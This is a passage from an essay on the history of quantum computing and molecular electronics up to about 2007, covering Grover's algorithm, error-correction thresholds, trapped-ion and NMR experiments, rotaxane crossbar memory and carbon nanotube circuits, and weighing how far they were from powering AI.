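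Lov Grover, also at Bell Labs, published a search algorithm in 1996 that applies to far more problems but gives a much smaller speedup. If one item in a list of N is the right one and can only be recognised by checking it, a classical computer has to check half the list on average. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all the items and repeats two operations. It reverses the sign of the right item's amplitude, then replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude.

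With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right item's amplitude gives 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with an average of 1/4. The second operation then gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a measurement is certain to find the right item after a single check. A longer list of N items needs about (π/4)√N rounds, whereas a machine that tried all the answers at once would need only one. A million items take about 785 rounds, compared with 500,000 classical checks on average. In 1997 Charles Bennett and three colleagues published a proof that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better on an unstructured list.

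A saving of this size is also easily lost if each quantum step is much slower than a classical one, which limits what the algorithm could do for AI. In April 2004, David DiVincenzo, a physicist at IBM and a member of the roadmap panel, gave a talk on why people wanted quantum computers. His slides, *Prospects for Quantum Computation* (DiVincenzo, 2004), listed factoring, several other problems in mathematics, and Grover's search, with scheduling appointments as an example of the last. He added in brackets that "some computations are not sped up at all!"

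### Error correction and the threshold theorem

Shor's algorithm needs far more than seven qubits to be useful. Its standard form uses three qubits for each bit of the number being factored, two in one register and one in the other. Factoring a 1,024-bit number, a common size for encryption keys at the time, would take about 3,000 qubits and, ignoring constant factors, about a billion operations. Qubits lose their state to their surroundings, a process known as decoherence, long before that many operations can be completed, and the gates are imprecise.

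Ordinary computers can protect a bit by storing it three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote goes wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03 per cent when p is 1 per cent. This method does not work for qubits, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit to see whether it has changed would destroy its state.

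Quantum error correction avoids both problems by spreading one qubit's state over several. A simple code turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. The three qubits are entangled, so they have a definite state together but not separately, and are not copies of the original. The machine then checks whether the first qubit matches the second, and whether the second matches the third. The results show which qubit has flipped, if any, but reveal nothing about α and β. The checks also correct small drifts, because they force a slightly rotated qubit to become either correct or fully flipped. The sign of β can also reverse, and protecting against both kinds of error takes at least five physical qubits.

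The gates that carry out the checks can fail too, so checking could do more harm than good. Theorists designed circuits in which it takes at least two faults to spoil the encoded, or logical, qubit. If each gate fails with probability p, a logical gate then fails with probability at most Cp², where C is a constant that depends on the circuit. This is an improvement whenever p is below 1/C, which *Quantum Error Correction and Fault-Tolerance* defines as the threshold, p_th.

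To reduce the error further, engineers can encode the encoded qubits again. The error rate at the second level is C(Cp²)², or C³p⁴. Each further level squares the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, which gives the general formula for k levels:

p_k = p_th (p / p_th)^(2^k).

The table applies it to a threshold of 1 per cent, three physical error rates and a code that uses seven qubits at each level. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* uses the same code in its derivation.

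| Levels of encoding | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Physical error 0.1% | Physical error 0.9% | Physical error 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻³ | 0.90% | 3% |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.81% | 9% |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.66% | 81% |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.43% | useless |
| 4 | 2,401 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.19% | useless |

If physical gates have an error rate one-tenth of the threshold, three levels of encoding reduce the error rate to one in ten billion. A computation of a billion operations would then succeed about nine times in ten. The 3,000 logical qubits needed to factor a 1,024-bit number would require about a million physical qubits, plus those that carry out the checks. If the gates are only slightly better than the threshold, the error rate falls so slowly with each level that encoding is barely worthwhile, and if they are worse than the threshold, each level increases the error rate.

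According to the threshold theorem, a quantum computation can be arbitrarily long if the physical error rate is below the threshold, and the overhead grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. Kurzweil worried that each extra qubit might make the engineering exponentially harder, but below the threshold it need not. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) describe the theorem as the main answer to people who doubt that large quantum computers are possible.

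According to *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes*, the original version of the theorem assumed that gates could act on qubits far apart and that the noise did not depend on earlier events. The threshold also depends on the code, the kind of noise and the gates available. Published estimates in 2004 ranged from less than 1 error in a million gates to 3 in 1,000, and experimenters usually aimed for 1 in 10,000.

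Their gates were at least a hundred times worse than that. Emanuel Knill, a mathematician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put the error of two-qubit gates at 3 per cent or more for both trapped ions and nuclear spins. *Introduction to NMR Quantum Information Processing* gives about 2 per cent for one system of seven nuclear spins.

Knill's *Quantum Computing with Very Noisy Devices*, published in *Nature* in 2005, gave evidence that a quantum computer could work with more than 3 per cent error per gate, and perhaps as much as 5 per cent. His method relies on small codes that only detect errors. Because discarding a faulty state is much easier than repairing it in the middle of a calculation, the machine prepares encoded states in advance, throws away any that show an error, and computes with the rest.

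The overhead is enormous, however. Knill estimated that at an error rate of 1 per cent, a small computation on 100 logical qubits would take 1.23 × 10¹⁴ physical CNOT gates. It would use about 1,000 of the specially prepared states that the hardest logical gates consume, or more than 100 billion physical gates per state. The gates would take 34 hours to run one after another at a billion a second. Knill thought this reasonable by the standards of ordinary processors, which already had 100 million transistors, but he called the 3 per cent scheme "extremely impractical".

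Knill based the high threshold on simulations of the first few levels of encoding, which he extrapolated to higher ones, and he listed a mathematical proof as an open problem. He also assumed that any two qubits could interact without delay, which he admitted was unrealistic. Still, the work made the experimenters' task look easier. By his account, a computer with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 now needed about the same resources as earlier designs had needed at 1 in 10,000.

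### Experiments from 2001 to 2006

The computer that factored 15 was a custom-made molecule with seven usable nuclei, five of fluorine and two of carbon. Each nucleus acts as a tiny magnet, which can point with or against an external magnetic field to represent 0 or 1. Radio pulses rotate the nuclei one at a time, and between pulses the nuclei influence one another, which provides the two-qubit gates. The technique is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which chemists routinely use to analyse molecules. The sample is a room-temperature liquid containing a vast number of identical molecules, and the detector picks up their average signal.

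Vandersypen and colleagues used about 300 pulses for the calculation with 7, which took up to 720 milliseconds. They got the right period, although decoherence distorted the signal considerably. According to *NMR Quantum Information Processing*, a 2004 review, this was the most complex quantum algorithm that anyone had run.

The experiment was an impressive demonstration of control, but the calculation itself was slight. The team had simplified the circuit by working out in advance that 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, which already reveals the period. That shortcut isn't available for large numbers. An ordinary IBM computer needed only a few minutes to simulate the experiment, including the noise. The team also warned that the result did not imply the method would scale up.

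The warning was justified because at room temperature the nuclei point almost at random, and only about one part in 100,000 of the sample contributes a useful signal. The signal also shrinks exponentially as more qubits take part. Negrevergne, Mahesh and colleagues faced this problem in 2006 when they used histidine, an amino acid, for *Benchmarking quantum control methods on a 12-qubit system*. They entangled twelve units of the molecule: eleven qubits and a pair of hydrogen nuclei that acted as one three-state system. The final signal was only 3 per cent of what perfect control would have given. For a ten-qubit state, they had to add up 4,000 scans to see the result clearly, whereas a reference measurement took two.

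Negrevergne and colleagues also had trouble designing their pulses on classical computers. One method gave precise pulses, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with the number of qubits. A simpler method avoided this growth, but its longer pulse sequences lost more of the signal, and it reached only ten qubits.

Trapped ions looked more promising for large machines. An ion is an electrically charged atom, so electric fields can hold a row of ions in a vacuum while lasers operate on them. In 2004 Chiaverini, Leibfried and colleagues used three beryllium ions at NIST to protect one qubit (*Realization of quantum error correction*). They encoded the qubit, rotated all three ions by the same angle to create errors, decoded it, measured the two helper ions and corrected the third according to the result. Earlier NMR experiments had also corrected errors, but Physics Today's *quantum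 error correction demonstrated with trapped ions* explains that their helper qubits could be used only once. The ions could be reset, which allows the repeated error correction that a long computation needs.

The correction worked as theory predicted, but the code corrected only flips, and its encoding and decoding gates had a fidelity (how closely a result matches the ideal one) of about 90 per cent. Chiaverini and colleagues found that, for small errors, the qubit would have stayed closer to its original state without encoding. The code gave a net benefit only for rotations above about one radian, at which each ion has a 23 per cent chance of flipping. The gates' error rate was therefore above the threshold, as the right-hand column of the table above would suggest.

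Two groups then set records for entanglement in December 2005. At NIST, Leibfried, Knill and colleagues (2005), in *Creation of a six-atom ‘Schrödinger cat’ state*, put six beryllium ions into an equal combination of "all 0" and "all 1" with a fidelity of at least 0.509. Anything above 0.5 indicates that all six ions are entangled, but the margin was too small to be convincing, so the team confirmed the entanglement with a separate test. They estimated an 18 per cent chance that the six ions would spontaneously emit light during one entangling gate, spoiling the state. Stray magnetic fields would also destroy the state in about three times the duration of the gate.

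In *Scalable multi-particle entanglement of trapped ions*, Häffner, Hänsel and colleagues at Innsbruck in Austria reported entangling eight calcium ions in a more robust state, a combination of the eight cases in which exactly one ion differs from the rest. Its fidelity was 0.72, compared with 0.85 for four ions. Making the state took less than a thousandth of a second, but measuring it completely took ten hours, because the team had to repeat the experiment 100 times in each of 3⁸ settings, or 656,100 times in all. At the same pace, twenty ions would take about 600 years. A working computer wouldn't need such a complete description of its state, but engineers would need a faster way to find its faults.

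Häffner and colleagues traced their errors to imperfect lasers and preparation and saw no fundamental obstacle to using more ions. This was a fair reading of the physics, but the engineering was less encouraging because several of the remedies conflicted. For example, spacing the ions further apart helped the laser hit one at a time but required weaker pulses, which took longer and left more time for noise to cause errors.

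### The 2004 roadmap

Most of the field was less advanced than the qubit counts in these experiments suggest. In 2004 the Experts Panel wrote that a few approaches could perform small numbers of operations on a few qubits, while "the bulk of the field is at the single-qubit stage". The panel surveyed seven main ways of making qubits, including ions, neutral atoms, particles of light and superconducting circuits, along with some more exotic ideas. Its members unanimously agreed that it was too early to tell which approach would succeed and that the eventual technology might not exist yet.

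They judged each approach by five conditions that DiVincenzo had set out:

1. a system of well-understood qubits that engineers can enlarge;
2. a way to set all the qubits to a simple starting state;
3. qubits that hold their state for much longer than a gate takes;
4. a set of gates from which any quantum computation can be built;
5. a way to measure individual qubits.

Two more conditions apply to machines that exchange qubits over a network. For the third condition, DiVincenzo specified in his slides that qubits should last more than 10,000 times as long as a gate. The six-ion state at NIST lasted only about three times as long. This is a harsh test because large entangled states decay faster than single qubits, but useful algorithms have to pass through such states.

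A machine must meet all of the conditions to be scaled up. Liquid NMR had the most impressive record of running algorithms, and the experiments with the most qubits in 2001 and 2006 both used it, but the panel did not expect it, in its existing form, to lead to a large computer. Some approaches with barely one working qubit had better long-term prospects.

The panel's goal for 2007 was to encode a logical qubit in several physical ones, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state to another set of qubits, which would take about ten physical qubits. Its goal for 2012 was to run a code with more than one level of encoding, which would take about fifty, near the limit of what ordinary computers could simulate. The panel described these goals as "ambitious but attainable" and stressed that they were not predictions.

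The eight ions of 2005 and the twelve nuclear-spin qubits of 2006 seemed close to the first goal only in number. The goal's purpose was repeated error correction, and the NIST team had shown one round against one kind of error, with gates too inaccurate to benefit from it in most cases. DiVincenzo was more cautious than the roadmap he had helped to write. His slides from the same month allowed ten years for ten or more qubits. Van Meter (2011) wrote in *State of the Art in Quantum Computer Architectures* that the 2012 goal would not be met as originally envisioned.

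Even a machine that met the second goal was meant to be a test bed for studying algorithms and designs. The panel expected it to run a simple instance of a relevant algorithm, and did not propose it as a rival to existing computers. The roadmap's introduction also states in brackets that it was "not known" whether quantum computers would have any advantage over conventional ones for general-purpose computation, which matters more for AI than either goal.

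### How far this was from AI

If each gate has a 3 per cent chance of error, the chance of completing n gates without an error is 0.97ⁿ, or 40 per cent for 30 gates and 5 per cent for 100. About 30 gates is therefore a reasonable limit for a computation without error correction. The factoring experiment could use 300 pulses because each pulse acted on a single nucleus, where errors are rarer, and because the detector averaged over many molecules.

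One pass through a neural network with a million weights takes a million multiplications. Such a network is very small by present standards, since Llama 3 405B has 405,000 times as many weights. Even if each multiplication took a single gate, the pass would be about 33,000 times too long for the quantum computers of 2006. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the usual long multiplication actually takes 64 one-bit products before any of the additions, so those computers could not have been relied on to finish one multiplication.

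Running the program many times and keeping the successful runs would not help, because a sequence of a million gates would succeed only once in about 10^13,228 attempts. Error correction could solve the problem in principle, but at an error rate of 3 per cent per gate it required Knill's most wasteful scheme. Even with an error rate thirty times lower, the example in the table would need 343 physical qubits for every logical one, when the record was about a dozen qubits in total.

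Quantum computers did no better on the other measures of AI hardware. The factoring experiment applied about 400 pulses a second, while IBM's Blue Gene/L performed more than 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005. At one bit per qubit, a single reading of the twelve-unit molecule could deliver at most 12 bits, too few for a 16-bit number. Nobody was mass-producing quantum processors, though a few start-ups, among them D-Wave in Canada, were already working on quantum technology. The panel noted that experiments with only a few qubits often required a lot of complex and expensive equipment.

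Faster algorithms could make up for slow hardware in breaking codes and in simulating molecules and materials, where the expected speedups were exponential. But neither the roadmap's main examples nor DiVincenzo's list included matrix multiplication, the main computation in a neural network. Anyone who forecast that quantum computers would replace silicon in AI was therefore assuming that researchers would find a new algorithm as well as build the machine.

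## Molecular electronics up to 2007

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, preferably made of carbon nanotubes, to replace silicon. Researchers had been working towards molecular circuits since the 1970s, and in January 2007 a team in California announced a memory whose switches were small clusters of molecules, spaced far more closely than the cells of any commercial chip. But most of the switches the team tested didn't work, and the rest wore out within ten uses. The circuit was also two-dimensional and could only store bits.

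### From a calculation to a switch

Histories of the field usually begin with *Molecular rectifiers* (1974), in which Arieh Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner of New York University proposed using a single organic molecule as a rectifier, a component that lets current pass more easily in one direction than in the other. In their molecule, a short insulating bridge joined a donor, which gives up electrons easily, to an acceptor, which takes them easily. When a voltage was applied in one direction, electrons would enter the acceptor from one electrode, cross the bridge to the donor by quantum tunnelling and leave through the other electrode. Sending electrons the opposite way would take a much higher voltage.

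Aviram and Ratner only calculated that their molecule would rectify current, and nobody made it. More than twenty years passed before Robert Metzger's group at the University of Alabama published convincing evidence of rectification in a layer of related molecules.

In 1997 Mark Reed of Yale University and colleagues measured the current through a junction that seemed to contain a single molecule. They used benzenedithiol, a ring of six carbon atoms with a sulphur atom at each end that sticks to gold. They bent a thin gold wire in a solution of the molecule until the wire snapped, let the liquid evaporate, and moved the broken ends together until a current flowed. The resistance was about 22 million ohms. In 2004 a group at Arizona State University measured a resistance about twenty times lower for the same molecule. The difference probably came from the contacts between the molecule and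 the gold, which neither group could see.

In 1999, Patrick Collier and colleagues at Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), made switches from rotaxanes. A rotaxane is a ring threaded onto a dumbbell-shaped molecule whose ends are too big for the ring to slip off. The team put a layer of rotaxanes between metal wires and combined several junctions into simple logic gates. Each junction contained millions of molecules and could be switched only once, because the voltage that opened it changed it permanently. By 2000 the group had a reversible switch, based on a molecule of two interlocked rings.

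### The optimism of 2001 and the Schön affair

In December 2001 the journal *Science* chose molecular-scale circuits as its breakthrough of the year. Several laboratories had built simple logic circuits from nanotubes and other very thin wires, but some of the most exciting results came from Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs. Schön reported transistors whose active part was a single layer of organic molecules, and then a version that switched using only a few molecules, perhaps one. He also reported that his molecular transistors could amplify, which the rotaxane switches could not, so his results seemed to remove the main obstacle to molecular logic.

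Other laboratories tried to repeat the work and failed. In the spring of 2002, physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical random noise. Bell Labs asked a committee led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University to investigate. In September it reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. He had kept no proper laboratory notebooks, had deleted most of his raw data and could not produce a working device. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct. Bell Labs dismissed him, and *Science* and *Nature* retracted 15 of his papers between them.

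Other groups had done the rotaxane experiments, so the inquiry did not directly cast doubt on them. But it discredited the best evidence that a transistor made from a few small molecules could amplify a signal.

### How a rotaxane crossbar stores a bit

The research groups working on rotaxanes arranged their switches in a crossbar, two sets of parallel wires laid across each other with a thin layer of molecules in between. Each crossing can store one bit, and the position of the molecules' rings determines its value.

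Chemistry World's *Rotaxanes race towards molecular RAM* describes the molecule in the 2007 memory. Its positively charged ring can rest at either of two places on the dumbbell. One is a group of atoms called tetrathiafulvalene, or TTF, which was also the donor in the molecule that Aviram and Ratner had imagined. The other is a dioxynaphthalene group. The voltages below come from *Molecular Electronic Crossbar Memory Circuits*, a chapter of the doctoral thesis of Jang Wook Choi, one of the memory paper's two lead authors.

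1. At rest the ring sits on the TTF. The molecule conducts poorly in this position, which represents 0.
2. To write a 1, the circuit applies between 1.5 and 2.3 volts across the crossing for a fifth of a second. The voltage pulls electrons off the TTF, which becomes positive and repels the ring. The ring slides to the other group and stays there for a while after the voltage ends. The molecule now conducts better.
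3. To read the bit, the circuit applies 0.2 volts and measures the current. This is too weak to move the ring.
4. To write a 0, the circuit applies 1.5 volts in the opposite direction, again for a fifth of a second, and the ring returns to the TTF.

The crossbar needs only 800 wires, 400 in each direction, to reach 160,000 crossings. To write a 1 at a single crossing with 2 volts, the circuit puts +1 volt on one of its wires and −1 volt on the other. That crossing receives the full 2 volts, while every other crossing on those two wires receives 1 volt.

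This works only if half the voltage never switches a junction. Choi and his colleagues saw no such switching. He considered this a major advantage over ferroelectric memory materials, whose switching voltage varies so much that half of it occasionally flips a bit.

Reading is harder, because the wires connect every crossing to every other. Current can bypass the selected crossing by flowing through three others, so a 0 surrounded by 1s may look like a 1. The usual remedy is to put a diode at each crossing to block current in the wrong direction. The rotaxane junctions already did this to some extent, and the team also grounded every wire that was not in use.

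### The 160-kilobit memory

James Heath's group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) built the memory, and Fraser Stoddart's group at UCLA supplied the rotaxanes. They published the result in *Nature* in January 2007. The crossbar was 13 micrometres across, about the size of a white blood cell. It had 400 silicon wires below and 400 titanium wires on top, each 16 nanometres wide, with centres 33 nanometres apart. This gave 10¹¹ crossings per square centimetre. Each crossing held about 300 molecules according to UCLA's announcement, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Ultra dense memory device uses molecular nanotechnology*, or about 100 according to Chemistry World.

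Making wires this fine was the main achievement. The group turned a stack of very thin layers of two semiconductors on its side and etched away the edges of one material to form a comb. They coated the comb's teeth with platinum and pressed them onto a wafer, leaving 400 parallel platinum wires as a stencil for etching the material underneath. Scientific American's *Futuristic High-Density Molecular Memory Chip Unveiled* quotes Heath as saying that the goal was always a technique for manufacturing at molecular dimensions, not just a memory circuit.

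The wires were too fine to test one at a time. The team's test contacts, made with an electron beam, each touched two to four wires, so each "effective bit" covered 4 to 16 crossings, usually 9. The team tested 128 effective bits, less than 1 per cent of the crossbar.

About half of the 128 bits responded in some way. Choi counted a bit as good if it carried at least 1.5 times as much current as a 1 than as a 0, and about a quarter, or roughly 32 bits, passed. Of all 128, 26 per cent let almost no current through and 22 per cent conducted all the time. Bad contacts and short circuits between neighbouring wires accounted for most of the others. The team stored the letters CIT, for California Institute of Technology, in good bits and read them back correctly.

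Most of the good bits failed after about six cycles of writing and erasing, and none survived more than ten. A stored 1 faded to 0 in 90 minutes on average, give or take 40. Writing each bit took a fifth of a second, so filling 160,000 bits one by one would take nearly nine hours, by which time the first ones would have faded. Jonathan Green, the other lead author, told Scientific American that such a memory would get its speed by switching many junctions at once.

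Heath's group had been building crossbars for years, each generation denser than the last. The first held 16 bits at 2.5 million bits per square centimetre, and density had since risen by a factor of 40,000. Reliability fell as the switches shrank. Choi writes that earlier devices had survived more than 1,000 cycles and that nearly all the junctions in larger, more widely spaced circuits worked. He blamed many of the new defects on sub-nanometre variations in the etching of the top wires.

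Much of the publicity concerned a forecast. In Caltech's press release, Heath called the memory "the sort of device that Intel would contemplate making in the year 2020". The date came from comparing areas. A cell of commercial DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, took up 0.0408 square micrometres, and a crossing took up 0.0011, which is 37 times less. Closing that gap takes 5.2 doublings. The release says density doubles every year, which would have given 2012, but its date of 2020 implies a doubling every two and a half years. Even the slower pace was uncertain, because manufacturers could see no clear way to keep shrinking their cells after 2013. (In the event, flash memory passed the predicted density before 2020 and DRAM did not.)

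The comparison also overstated the molecular memory's advantage. Each DRAM cell stores one usable bit, whereas the molecular circuit needed about nine crossings for each effective bit, and only a quarter of those bits worked. That makes 36 crossings, or 0.039 square micrometres, per usable bit, almost exactly the size of a DRAM cell in 2007. The circuit as tested therefore had no real advantage over memory already on sale. Better contacts and etching could have recovered most of the lost density, and Choi thought the wires could be packed about six times more tightly still.

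### Doubts about the molecules

The case for molecular switches depended on the molecules doing the switching. If the ring's position determines the current, a switch can in principle shrink to a single molecule, and chemists can improve it by redesigning that molecule. But *Room Temperature Molecular Memory Observed from a Nanowell Device* (Gergel, Majumdar and colleagues, 2004) described a continuing debate about whether the switching in some devices came exclusively from the molecules.

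The most damaging evidence came from HP, which had helped start the rotaxane work. In 2004 Duncan Stewart and colleagues compared three very different molecules between platinum and titanium electrodes, including a rotaxane and a simple fatty acid with no ring to move. All three devices switched in much the same way, so the team concluded that the electrodes, or their contact with the molecules, were mainly responsible.

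Chun Ning Lau and colleagues then looked for where the current flowed by pressing on the top electrode with the tip of an atomic force microscope and recording how the current changed from point to point. Pressing one tiny spot changed the current sharply, but only when the device was on. They suggested that a thin conducting filament grew through the molecular layer and dissolved again. Stewart described something similar in a 2005 conference talk, *Electronic Conduction and Switching in Metal / Molecule / Metal Structures*. One or two channels less than 30 nanometres wide seemed to dominate the switching, so most of the molecules in the much wider junctions contributed little. HP's study of such effects later contributed to its work on memristors.

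Other experiments supported the original explanation. *Molecularly inherent voltage-controlled conductance switching*, published in *Nature Materials*, reports tests of one molecule under a scanning tunnelling microscope, between crossed wires, and between electrodes and a magnetic bead. The molecule switched in response to voltage in all three set-ups. Agreement between such different contacts is good evidence that the molecule itself switched, but it doesn't show that rotaxanes did so between metal wires.

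Choi accepted HP's result for rotaxanes between two metal electrodes and said it was why his group used silicon for the bottom wires. He also offered evidence that the rings were moving in the new memory. Its stored 1s faded in about 90 minutes, compared with 58 minutes in much larger devices the group had studied thoroughly, and he considered the two figures statistically equivalent. This fits the molecular explanation, but with an uncertainty of 40 minutes, many other processes would have fitted too.

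### Computing with defective parts

Even a perfect molecular switch would have been hard to compute with, and Likharev and Strukov, in *CMOL*, were frank about the difficulties.

In 2005, Konstantin Likharev and Dmitri Strukov, physicists at Stony Brook University in New York, wrote a review promoting hybrids of silicon and molecules. They began by explaining why molecules alone would not be enough.

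The first difficulty is gain, the ability to amplify a signal. Two-terminal switches such as rotaxanes lack it. If each switch passed on 80 per cent of the voltage it received, about a tenth would be left after ten switches. Likharev and Strukov argued that adding a third terminal would do little to help, because a transistor about one nanometre in size could hardly achieve a voltage gain above one by any known physical effect.

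One proposal was to restore signals with pairs of two-terminal switches that snap into one state or the other. To compete with good transistors, such a switch would have to flip in a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) at full voltage, yet hold its state for hours at half voltage. Doubling the voltage would therefore have to speed up switching by a factor of at least 10¹⁶. The best process Likharev and Strukov knew of sped it up by a factor of less than 10¹⁰.

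Manufacturing was just as serious a problem. No group was known to be able to attach molecules to prefabricated electrodes with an acceptable success rate, even for single devices. The successful samples differed in how much current they carried and sometimes in how the current varied with voltage, probably because the chemical groups at the ends of a molecule can attach to metal in more than one position.

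HP had already shown that a computer could work with many faulty parts. *A Defect-Tolerant Computer Architecture* (Heath, Kuekes and colleagues, 1998) described Teramac, an experimental machine with about 220,000 hardware defects, any one of which could have stopped a conventional computer. About 3 per cent of its 7.7 million parts were defective, according to Tech Monitor. Its reprogrammable chips had many more connections than any one task needed. Software located and recorded the faults, then routed each computation around them. The chips ran at only 1 megahertz, but so many worked in parallel that some configurations were 100 times as fast as a high-end workstation. Physics World's *Computer heal thyself* (1998) notes that manufacturers were throwing away up to 12 per cent of their memory chips as defective, so the idea had uses in silicon too.

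Heath's group applied the same method to the 160-kilobit memory, mapping the good bits and using only those. But Teramac was built from ordinary, durable silicon parts, and 97 per cent of them worked, compared with 25 per cent of the memory's bits. If good bits are scattered at random, recording where they are takes at least 0.81 bits of reliable memory per location, by Claude Shannon's formula for information. Each location supplies only 0.25 usable bits on average, so the map would need more than three times as much memory as it made available.

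### Likharev's hybrid circuits

Likharev's group designed CMOL to combine the strengths of CMOS and molecular electronics. Ordinary CMOS transistors amplify signals and handle input and output, while a crossbar of molecular switches on top of them provides high device density.

The two layers differ greatly in scale. The silicon features might be 32 nanometres wide and the wires above them only 3, so the silicon layer needs a way to reach each wire separately. The CMOL design has a regular grid of tiny pins on the silicon, with the crossbar turned at a slight angle to the grid. The angle α satisfies

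sin α = F_nano / (β F_CMOS),

where F_nano and F_CMOS are half the spacing between neighbouring wires in the crossbar and the silicon, and β depends on the size of the silicon cells. Moving from one pin to the next in the adjoining row then moves the connection over by exactly one crossbar wire. Two pins, one for each direction of wire, select a single molecular switch, and the layers need no precise alignment.

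Likharev and Strukov calculated how many bad switches different circuits could tolerate. Their results varied enormously.

| Circuit | Requirement | Tolerable share of bad switches |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, simple repair | ten times as dense as silicon memory | 0.1% |
| Memory, simple repair | denser than silicon memory | 2% |
| Memory, best possible repair | denser than silicon memory | 15% |
| Logic, 32-bit adder | 99% of circuits work | 22% |
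| Neural network recalling stored patterns | 99% of the output correct | 85% |

Three-quarters of the tested bits in the memory that Heath's group built were defective, far more than the limits for memory and logic allowed. Only the neural network could have tolerated such a failure rate. The comparison with memory and logic understates the problem, because those limits were calculated only for missing molecules, whereas 22 per cent of Heath's tested bits were stuck in a conducting state, which can disturb other bits on the same wires.

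Neural networks also suit a crossbar because it can do their main calculation directly. In Lee, Ma and Likharev, in *CMOL CrossNets*, the silicon circuits act as the network's units and the molecular switches as its weights. Each unit applies a voltage to a wire. A switch at a crossing passes on a current equal to the voltage times the switch's conductance, and the currents add up on the wire that crosses it:

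I_k = Σ_j G_jk V_j.

Here V_j is the voltage from unit j, G_jk is the conductance of the switch between units j and k, and I_k is the total current arriving at unit k. This multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. The crossbar does the whole multiplication at once, where the weights are stored, whereas a conventional chip has to fetch the weights from memory first.

A single switch is only on or off, so Lee and colleagues combined switches into square blocks. A block of n × n switches gives 2n² + 1 levels, or 33 for a four-by-four block. They estimated that about 30 levels were enough for 1 per cent accuracy. The simplest method was to train the network in software on an ordinary computer, round off the weights and copy them into the switches. They also designed methods for training on the chip itself, which would be useful for networks too large to train in software.

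With wires 4 nanometres wide, Likharev and Strukov expected about 10²⁰ simple operations per second on each square centimetre, for less than 100 watts. That rate is a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate for the whole brain. Each operation would use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. An H100 in Meta's training run used nearly two million times as much energy per operation, although its operations were more precise.

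In an example from Lee and colleagues, a molecular chip smaller than one square centimetre would compare every part of a four-megapixel image with about 1,000 stored faces in 100 microseconds. They estimated that a conventional processor performing 30 billion operations a second would take three hours. However, the network they described, with four layers of about 1,000 units each, implies a much smaller calculation. The conventional processor would finish it in ten to twenty minutes, which is still millions of times slower than the molecular chip.

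Likharev and Strukov also described a system 30 centimetres square with about as many units and connections as the human cerebral cortex. At 100 watts per square centimetre, it would draw 90 kilowatts. At 1 watt per square centimetre, it would draw 900 watts and still run about 10,000 times as fast as the brain. They hoped that training could bring such a machine to the level of a newborn child's brain, and that it might then develop further by itself. Like Moravec and Kurzweil in their forecasts, they treated hardware as the main obstacle, and they had little evidence about the training. In simulations, their networks had restored corrupted black-and-white images and learned to detect whether three binary inputs contained an odd number of 1s.

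No CMOL chip existed, and all the figures for speed and density assumed that someone would learn to assemble the molecules reliably. Likharev and Strukov estimated that the first integrated circuits would take 10 to 20 years. They also compared CMOL with a low estimate of what silicon could do, writing that ordinary computers limited neural networks to a few hundred units.

### Carbon nanotube transistors

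Carbon nanotubes avoided the problem of gain. A nanotube is a single molecule, but it can be micrometres long, and a semiconducting one can serve as the channel of a transistor. Groups at Delft University of Technology and IBM made such transistors in 1998. By 2001 both had built simple logic circuits from them, and the Delft transistors had a gain above ten.

It was much harder to control which kind of nanotube was produced. A nanotube is either a semiconductor or a metal, depending on the angle at which its sheet of carbon atoms is rolled up. With ordinary production methods, about a third of the tubes were metallic and could not be switched off. IBM found in 2001 that it could burn out the metallic tubes in a bundle with a strong current while the gates protected the semiconducting ones. This helped with individual devices, but a processor would have needed the right tubes in millions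 of exact positions. Likharev and Strukov doubted that nanotubes could even serve as wiring in their hybrids, because nobody could place them to within a few nanometres.

In March 2006 Zhihong Chen, Joerg Appenzeller and colleagues at IBM and two universities avoided the placement problem by building a whole circuit on one nanotube. The nanotube was 18 micrometres long and carried twelve transistors side by side. The team made both transistor types that CMOS requires by using palladium for some gates and aluminium for others. Ten of the transistors formed a ring of five inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. The other two carried the signal out for measurement.

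A ring with an odd number of inverters can never settle, because a signal comes back reversed after each trip round. It oscillates at a frequency of

f = 1 / (2Nτ),

where N is the number of inverters and τ the delay in each. The circuit reached 52 megahertz, which means a delay of about 1.9 nanoseconds per inverter. A nanotube ring oscillator that the Delft group built in 2001 had managed about 5 hertz. The team attributed most of the remaining delay to the metal contacts and wiring around the tube, so the nanotube itself could probably have gone faster.

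The circuit was better evidence that nanotubes could replace silicon than anything available when Kurzweil chose them, because it had gain and used the same kind of logic as ordinary chips. But it had twelve transistors, while Intel's Core 2 Duo, released the same year, had 291 million, about 24 doublings more. A ring oscillator also performs no useful calculation, and engineers build one to measure the speed of their transistors.

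### The memory as a store of weights

The 160-kilobit memory, the largest of these circuits, could hold at most 20,000 neural network weights at eight bits each. LeNet-5, a network that read handwritten digits in 1998, had about 60,000.

The whole crossbar would have held only about 4,400 usable bits, or 550 weights, because each effective bit took up nine crossings and only a quarter of those bits worked. It could not have been used for training, which changes each weight many times, because no bit lasted more than ten cycles. Even storing a trained network would have worn out the memory in less than a day, since the weights would have needed rewriting about every hour.

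If every crossing had worked, could be addressed separately and had kept its state, the weights of Llama 3 405B, at eight bits each, would have fit on about 32 square centimetres of such a crossbar. In Caltech's release, Heath said he could not tell whether a commercial version would ever go into a laptop.

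## Where AI's computing power came from after 2005

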